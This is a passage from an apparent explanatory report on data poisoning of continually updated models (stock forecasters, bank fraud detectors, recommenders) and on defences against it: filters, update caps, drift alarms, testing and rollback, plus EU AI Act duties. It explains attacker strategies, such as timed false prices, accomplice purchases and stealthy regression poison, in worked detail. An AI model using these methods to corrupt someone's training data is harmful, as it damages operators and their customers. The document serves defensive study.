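| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5–19.7% |

Replacing the original tweet worked far better than adding one, but an ordinary user can't do that. The attack also required access to the model.

In a trading simulation of about two years, an investor who started with $10,000 ended with about $7,500 without the attack and $4,300 with it, a difference of $3,200. Few firms would keep using a model that lost money even without an attack, so the result is weak evidence of how much an attack would cost a firm with a profitable model.

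Later work studies attacks on larger models and on forecasts that give more than the direction of a price. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) showed that small input changes can also mislead models that forecast a range of possible stock prices with probabilities. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) describes attacks on the trend of forecasts by N-HiTS, a neural network trained on 360 S&P 500 stocks to forecast 20 days of prices from the previous 100.

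Luszczynski allowed the attacker to change each daily price by up to 2 percent of the stock's median price. The attack doubled the average upward slope between the first and last points of the forecast. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the slope still rose by about 30 percent. A second network trained to recognise altered price histories was right 52 to 56 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. But the attacker needs full access to the model and must alter months of stored prices.

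### When an altered input becomes lasting poison

None of these studies updated a forecaster incrementally on data that an attacker was manipulating. A brief search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, and Zeng and colleagues mention none on price forecasting in their review of data poisoning.

An altered input would affect forecasts after the one it was meant to change only if the firm kept the altered value for training instead of replacing it with the official price. The input and its label would also have to train the model on a false relationship, and the unaltered records in the same update would have to be too few or too weak to cancel the effect.

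A forecaster with a single past value shows how this can happen. Let c(t) be the change in a stock's price on day t, in dollars. The model predicts that the next day's change will be θc(t), and after each day it takes the incremental step

θ ← θ + η(c(t+1) − θc(t))c(t)

Suppose η = 0.01 and θ = 0.1, so the model expects a tenth of each day's rise or fall to continue. The stock has been steady at $100. A hacked feed reports $104 for one day and then the true price again.

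The false price first fools the forecaster, which predicts a further rise of $0.40. So far this is evasion. On the next day the feed returns to $100, and the firm has a complete record in which a rise of $4 came before a fall of $4. The update gives

θ = 0.1 + 0.01 × (−4 − 0.4) × 4 = −0.076

One more record, a fall of $4 followed by no change, brings θ to −0.064. The forecaster now predicts that rises will reverse, and it will apply this pattern to every later price change, including genuine ones.

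Other versions of the false price have different effects. The true price stays at $100 in all of them:

| Prices in the training data | Daily changes | θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Official prices only | 0, 0, 0 | 0.100 |
| $104 for one day, then $100 | +4, −4, 0 | −0.064 |
| $104 from then on | +4, 0, 0 | 0.084 |
| Rises to $104 over four days and stays there | +1, +1, +1, +1, 0 | 0.125 |

Most of the damage in the second row comes from the return to the true price. An attacker could produce the same record through trades, by buying enough to push the price to $104 and waiting for other traders to push it back. The attacker would lose money when the price fell, but the fall would complete the poisoned record. The record would also appear in the official prices, so comparing feeds would not expose it.

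The effect grows roughly with the square of the false change, so with $102 in place of $104, θ falls only to 0.054. A two-cent alteration, the relative size that Nehemya and colleagues used, is too small to notice, but in this model it moves θ by less than 0.00001, which makes it nearly useless as poison.

A neural network can react strongly to a tiny pattern, so an update might change its parameters more. But if the label still records the actual price movement, the update trains the network to predict correctly despite the pattern. In fraud detection, by contrast, an unnoticed theft enters a bank's training data labeled as legitimate.

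As a defence, Nehemya and colleagues retrained their networks on altered inputs with correct labels. When these inputs made up 40 percent of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90 percent to around 70 percent. Accuracy on unaltered data also fell, from almost 70 percent to just under 60 percent. An attacker who could alter that much of a firm's stored data might therefore make its forecasts worse in general, while the original attack became less effective. Nehemya and colleagues do not say whether retraining started from the existing parameters, so this is only indirect evidence about incremental updates.

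An attacker who posts text controls the model's input, but the market normally determines the label. If the attacker posted the same praise of a company on random days, the model would mostly learn that the praise doesn't predict the price. To make the model associate the praise with a falling price, the attacker would have to post it mainly on days before the price fell, which requires a good forecast.

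How long the poison lasts depends on the type of update. If honest daily changes are typically about $1, each daily update closes about 1 percent of the gap in the one-lag model on average, and θ stays below zero for about 49 trading days. If the forecaster instead updated once every 20 trading days, averaging over the records since the last update, θ would move only from 0.1 to about 0.09 at the same learning rate. Full retraining on 1,000 days of such data would give a θ of about 0.081. That shift is much smaller than the shift from daily updates, but it would return at every retraining for as long as the false price stayed in the dataset.

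## Detecting, limiting and undoing poisoned updates

The easiest defence is to reject bad records as they arrive, because a false price can't poison a forecaster that never trains on it. If that fails, the operator can limit how much a record changes the model, test the changed model before releasing it to users, or restore an older version after discovering the attack. All of these have drawbacks even when nobody is attacking.

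### Filtering records on arrival

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses four filters for a linear model that updates incrementally after every record:

- The norm filter rejects a record if the length of its input x exceeds a limit R.
- The labelling oracle lets the attacker supply only the input. A person or a trusted program then sets the label.
- The centroid filter calculates the average input of each class from clean data. It rejects a record that lies further than τ from the average of the class on its label.
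- The slab filter uses the same two averages, μ₊ and μ₋, but measures distance only along the line that joins them. It accepts a record with label y if |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| is at most τ.

The attacker knows the filter and wants to move the weights to a chosen target, such as the reverse of the correct weights. As in the toy fraud model, each record pushes the weights in the direction yx.

Poisoning is fast if the filter accepts small records that point straight at the target weights. About C log(λ/ε) such records bring the model's weights within ε of the target, where λ is the length of the target weights and C depends on the filter and the learning rate. Getting ten times closer therefore takes only a fixed number of extra records. Poisoning is impossible if all accepted directions lie in a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in the target's direction.

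| Filter | Poisoning is fast if | Poisoning is impossible if |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Small, correctly labelled records point at the target | All correctly labelled records lie in a convex region that misses the target's direction |
| Centroid | τ exceeds the length of the shorter class average | τ is small and both class averages push the weights away from the target |
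| Slab | The accepted band for either class contains the zero input | Both bands contain only records that push the weights away from the target |

When neither condition holds, the result varies. A tighter norm filter only slows the attack, and when R is small, halving R roughly doubles the number of records the attacker needs. The labelling oracle would not stop the accomplice at the bank, whose purchases are legitimate.

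#### A slab filter on the fraud model

Suppose that in the bank's clean data the average fraud is (2, 1), or £200 above usual from a new device, and the average legitimate payment is (0, −1). The difference is (2, 2), so the filter uses only 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is 6 for the average fraud and −2 for the average legitimate payment.

With τ = 2, the filter accepts a payment labelled legitimate only if this value is between −4 and 0, and one labelled fraud only if it is between 4 and 8. The accomplice's purchase, (1, 1), has a value of 4 and a "legitimate" label, so the bank doesn't train on it. No accepted record can lower the sum of the two weights, which is the score for that kind of payment, so the accomplice's attack is impossible however many accounts take part.

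But the same filter rejects payments from honest customers with new phones, so the model could never learn that new devices had become less suspicious. It also allows the opposite attack: legitimate payments of the form (−1, −1) pass the filter and raise the score, which would help someone who wants the bank to block more honest customers.

The averages come from clean data and then stay fixed, so an attacker can't gradually shift them, as one could in Kloft and Laskov's detector. But concept drift makes them outdated, and if the operator refreshes them from the stream, an attacker can poison them.

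#### Easy and hard learning tasks

The researchers tested every filter except the labelling oracle on breast cancer records, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The attacker added 80 to 200 records at the end of the stream and tried to reverse the model. The norm filter was the weakest. The slab filter was the strongest and could stop the attack while still accepting 70 to 80 percent of the clean records.

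In a second test, the attacker supplied 10 percent of the records at random positions and tried to cause errors throughout the stream. The slab filter again worked best. Error rates were mostly lowest when a filter accepted 70 or 90 percent of clean records, because stricter filters discarded too much clean data and looser ones let in too much poisoned data.

The damage also depended on how hard the task was to learn. Two constructed examples show why, both with only a norm filter and one poisoned record for every ten clean ones:

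- In the easy task, the input is a single number, +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Every clean record teaches the model the whole rule, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10 percent of clean records.
- In the hard task, there are 10,000 features and each clean record involves only one of them. With a probability above 99 percent, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean records.

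In the hard task, one poisoned record can shift all 10,000 weights slightly, while an honest record corrects just one. The same pattern appeared in the real data, where the breast cancer dataset, with nine features, had the lowest error rate and the film review dataset had the highest. With weak filters, the attack on film reviews caused more errors than there were poisoned records. A recommender resembles the hard task in that an honest click provides information about only one user and one item.

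#### Poison that looks normal

Filters of this kind rely on poisoned records looking unusual. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that avoids this. The targets were regression models, which predict a number, such as a price. The attacker maximises

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

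The attacker ignores detection when α = 1 and prioritises staying hidden when α = 0.1. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

The researchers tested three established defences on data about loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. TRIM repeatedly trains on only the records with the smallest errors. Huber regression gives less weight to records with large errors, and SEVER looks for records with an unusual effect on the gradient. With α = 0.1, most of these defences left the model with a larger error than no defence did.

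In a constructed example, the poisoned records lay close to the clean ones, so TRIM kept all the poisoned ones and dropped several honest records with larger errors. The resulting model was further from the correct one than a model trained without TRIM. When a large share of the records is poisoned, the model can move so far towards them that the honest records have the larger errors.

The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, also estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and uses this to set the range of records it accepts. Poisoned data tend to widen that range, so BayesClean drops fewer honest records. It did better than most other defences when more than about 20 to 30 percent of the records were poisoned.

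All these models trained on a complete, randomly split dataset, so the results apply to full retraining and don't directly test incremental updates. Each hidden record also does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Supplying enough records is easier for someone who controls much of the data on an obscure product than for a thief who supplies 0.1 percent of a bank's transfers.

### Limiting what one record or account can change

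An operator can also accept a record but cap its effect, for example with gradient clipping. In the toy fraud model, the accomplice's first purchase moves the weights by a distance of 0.125. If the bank limits every update to 0.05, the accomplice needs 29 purchases instead of 15. Clipping also makes the model learn more slowly from honest records, including the first reports of a new kind of fraud.

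Bose and colleagues treat the learning rate and the regularization term as settings that an operator can tune against poisoning. With a regularization strength of ρ, their running average becomes

m(t) = (1 − η − ηρ)m(t−1) + ηx(t)

In the long run, the estimate settles at the average of the incoming records divided by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the regularization strength. The learning rate doesn't affect this value, so a lower rate slows the poison without reducing its eventual effect. Suppose honest records average 10 and the attacker raises 5 percent of the records by 20. Without regularization, the estimate settles at 11 instead of 10. With ρ = 0.1, the attack raises the estimate by 0.91 instead of 1, but even without an attack the estimate would be 9.09, which is 0.91 too low.

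To balance the two, the researchers choose the settings that minimise

expected loss without an attack + κ × upper limit on the damage from an attack

where κ is the importance the operator gives to safety. Because the operator doesn't know the future data, they average this sum over many simulated data sources. Earlier guarantees covered only attackers who fix their poison before training starts, while this one covers attackers who watch the model and adapt. So far, however, the researchers have worked it out only for averages and linear classifiers.

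Capping the number of training examples taken from each account per day forces an attacker to use more accounts or take more days. If the bank trains on at most three purchases per account each day, the accomplice needs five accounts or five days to place fifteen purchases. This should work better at a bank that checks each customer's identity than on a video platform where anyone can sign up. The cap does not protect features based on one account's history.

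#### What PORE guarantees

*PORE*, the 2023 paper on recommenders, turns the idea of limiting each user's influence into a proof. It works as follows:

1. The operator draws a random group of users and trains a separate recommender on their ratings alone.
2. The operator repeats this many times, up to 100,000 in the experiments.
3. Each of these recommenders votes for the items it would show a given user.
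4. The user sees the N items with the most votes.

A fake user can affect only the recommenders whose group includes that user. For each genuine user, the paper calculates a number r such that at least r of the N recommended items stay the same with up to e fake users, whatever ratings they give. The calculation relies on sampling and held with 99.9 percent confidence in the experiments.

The protection weakens as fake users are added. One dataset has 943 genuine users, and each group has 200 members. With one fake user, about 79 percent of the groups contain no fake, compared with about 30 percent with five and about 9 percent with ten. Smaller groups resist more fake users but make less accurate recommendations. Without an attack, the voting system was about as accurate as a single recommender.

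The guarantee covers attacks that make recommendations worse in general, but not attacks that promote a particular product. If seven of ten recommended items are safe, an attacker may still get a product into one of the other three places. The researchers leave a guarantee against promotion attacks for later work.

The proof also assumes that the operator trains every recommender from scratch on one fixed table of ratings. Incremental updating breaks this assumption. If the operator draws new groups for every update, each recommender trains on new users' ratings while retaining what it learned from earlier ones. With one fake user, only about 9 percent of the recommenders would still be untouched by that user's ratings after ten updates.

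The operator could avoid that by assigning users to groups permanently. But the proof also requires genuine users' ratings to be the same with or without an attack. On a live service, people rate what they see, so fake users who change the recommendations also change what genuine users rate. Those altered ratings would then reach even the groups without a fake user.

### Drift alarms under attack

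Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, explain that drift detectors usually give two signals, a warning and a drift alarm. After a warning, the operator starts storing recent records and trains a new model on them in the background. The new model replaces the old one after a drift alarm.

This gives an attacker a reason to trigger an alarm. If 60 of the 300 records in the store are malicious when the alarm comes, the new model learns from data that are 20 percent poisoned, however much clean history the old model had learned from. An attacker can also hide a real change so that the model adapts too late, which would benefit a thief with a new method.

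Most detectors can't distinguish an attack from real drift because they measure only how much has changed. DDM raises an alarm when errors become more frequent, and EDDM when the gaps between errors get shorter. ADWIN compares older records with newer ones. All three would respond the same way to an accomplice's fifteen purchases and to fifteen honest customers with new phones.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks that insert individual bad records from attacks that imitate an entire new pattern. Their detector is a neural network that learns a compressed description of the stream and tries to reconstruct each record from it. When its reconstructions get worse, the stream has probably changed. The network limits the influence of poisoned records during training to keep them from corrupting this description. They report that the detector was highly robust, including on streams where only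 some records had labels.

Limiting the influence of odd records should help most when the poisoned records are a scattered minority. If an attacker supplies a consistent pattern that honest customers could also have produced, no calculation on the records alone can separate poisoned records from honest ones. The operator then needs outside information, such as what they can learn by calling the customers or checking who opened the accounts.

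#### Five stream learners under poisoning

*Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested drift alarms and a defence on five models that learn incrementally from the network traffic of internet-connected devices. The attacker poisoned up to 100 percent of the training records, either by flipping labels or by adding input noise of up to 10 percent of a feature's range.

EDDM, the most sensitive of the three detectors tested, did not reliably indicate poisoning. With no attack, it raised 13 alarms for one model, and for another it raised two in one run and 13 in a second. The researchers also counted the alarms that coincided with a poisoned record, and found none with flipped labels and at most one per run with noise. That count is hard to interpret because in one test the attacker had flipped every training label, so any alarm on a training record would have coincided with poison.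 The alarms may refer to other records.

The defence, adversarial training, adds a second copy of each batch after altering it with the same attack. The table shows accuracy with the label-flipping version:

| Model | No attack, no defence | No attack, defence | All labels flipped, no defence | All labels flipped, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 42.9% | 5.8% | 54.3% |
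| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 90.6% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 70.3% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Without an attack, the defence ruined four of the five models. It helped three of them when all labels were wrong, but probably only because the data appear to have just two classes. With two classes, flipping a wrong label restores the correct one, so the extra copies would have carried true labels.

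The undefended results are weak evidence too. A model that gives every record the more common label gets an accuracy of 94.2 percent, and the precision that Nwokoye and colleagues report for three of the five models is consistent with those models doing this. Training on artificial frauds, as Paladini and colleagues did, avoids the main flaw of this defence because each added record is correctly labelled for what it depicts.

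### Testing and delaying an update

Before releasing an update, an operator can apply it to a copy of the model and test the copy on trusted data (records that have verified labels and that no attacker could have supplied). This would catch even an accumulative attack like Pang and colleagues' before it reached users.

The test should record the loss as well as the accuracy. After five of the accomplice's purchases, the toy model still blocks a known fraud of the form (1, 1), so its accuracy on that record hasn't changed, but its loss has more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.27.

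A small trusted set will miss small effects. If it has 1,000 payments and the model's true accuracy is 95 percent, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. An attack on one rare type of payment is even harder to detect. If that type makes up 20 of 10,000 trusted payments, misjudging all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. The operator would have to test that type separately, which means guessing which type the attacker is targeting.

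The comparison should also include an old version of the model. If the operator allows each update to lose 0.1 points against the version just before it, fifty updates can lose five points without failing a test. An update that adapts correctly to drift may also fail if the trusted set is too old. Keeping the set current requires new verified labels, which can take weeks in fraud detection.

#### What the delay costs

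Testing updates delays them, and the advertising experiment by Liu and colleagues indicates how much a recommender loses from the delay. Compared with copying new parameters every 30 minutes, copying them every five hours lost about a third of the benefit of updating, and copying them hourly lost less than a tenth.

A fixed five-hour delay would probably hurt performance more than the five-hour interval did, because with the interval the serving model was on average only about two and a half hours behind. The harm would also be greater for a service that recommends minutes-old videos, such as Instagram Reels.

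An operator could delay only the riskiest updates, such as those to items with few contributors, and release the rest at once. In ByteDance's system, the shared weights reach users only once a day anyway, so testing them first would make them only slightly more out of date. Testing would also make little difference to the freshness of a stock forecaster that updates every 20 trading days. A short delay would probably do little harm in fraud detection too, if Dasari's results hold for other banks' data.

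### Going back after an attack

Suppose the bank saves its fraud model every night. An accomplice makes the fifteen purchases on day 1, just after a save. Over the following days the bank also trains on fifteen confirmed frauds of the same form, (1, 1), and on day 10 it discovers the accomplice. The table compares the bank's options, leaving out all other records.

| What the bank does | Score for a payment (1, 1) | Fraud probability |
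|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.04 | 74% |
| Deletes the purchases from its records | 1.04 | 74% |
| Adds back the 2.10 that the purchases took off the score | 3.14 | 96% |
| Restores the model saved before the attack | 2.00 | 88% |
| Restores it and trains on the fifteen confirmed frauds again | 2.31 | 91% |

Only the last option gives the bank the model it would have had without the attack. Deleting the purchases does not change the model, because their effect is already in the weights and incremental updates do not use old records. If the bank fully retrained the model each time, deleting them would be enough, because the next model would be trained without them.

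Adding back the purchases' original effect overshoots, because they also changed what the model learned later. The poisoned model rated the confirmed frauds as less suspicious than it should have, so each caused a larger correction. Together they raised the score by 1.14, when they would have raised an unpoisoned model's score by 0.31.

#### Ten days of lost learning

Restoring an old model without retraining it also discards all the updates from honest users since it was saved. If a service receives a million records a day and one percent are malicious, going back ten days removes the effect of 100,000 malicious records and 9.9 million honest ones.

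If the service has stored the data stream, it can replay the clean records to the restored model. At five times the live speed, catching up takes two and a half days, including the time needed to process records that arrive during the replay. Until then, users get either the poisoned model or the outdated one.

The operator also has to know when the attack began. If the service keeps each nightly copy for only a week, every copy is poisoned by day 10 of the attack. An operator who can't tell which records were malicious may have to leave out all records from the suspicious accounts and period, including honest ones.

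Even a careful replay can leave some effects of the attack in place. If fake clicks made a recommender promote a product for ten days, the honest clicks from that time are responses to the manipulated recommendations. A bank would also have to recalculate features such as a customer's average spending, because they include the malicious payments.

#### Snapshots built for machine failure

Liu and colleagues report that ByteDance saves its training parameters once a day, in case a machine breaks down. In their example, the model is spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01 percent chance of failing on a given day. One machine then fails about every ten days, and the service loses one day of feedback from about 15,000 of its 15 million daily users. They found almost no loss of quality from saving only once a day.

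To undo ten days of poisoning this way, the operator would have to restore all 1,000 machines to a state ten days old. That would lose ten days of feedback from 15 million users, 10,000 times as much as the failure in the example. The finding that daily copies are good enough for recovering from breakdowns therefore doesn't show that they are good enough after an attack.

A recommender with a separate vector for each user and video might need a smaller repair. If the attacker promoted one video, the operator could restore only that video's vector and delete those of the fake accounts. Some of the poison would remain, because the attack would also have changed the shared weights and the vectors of real users who saw the video.

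### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops and poisoning, but only in systems the Act classes as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The developer must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The article doesn't prescribe a particular filter, test or way of restoring a model.

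Fraud detection generally falls outside these duties. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but explicitly exempts those that detect financial fraud. Ordinary shopping and video recommenders are not on the list, and neither are stock forecasters. A bank that also used its fraud model to set customers' credit scores would probably come under Article 15 for that use.

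The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.
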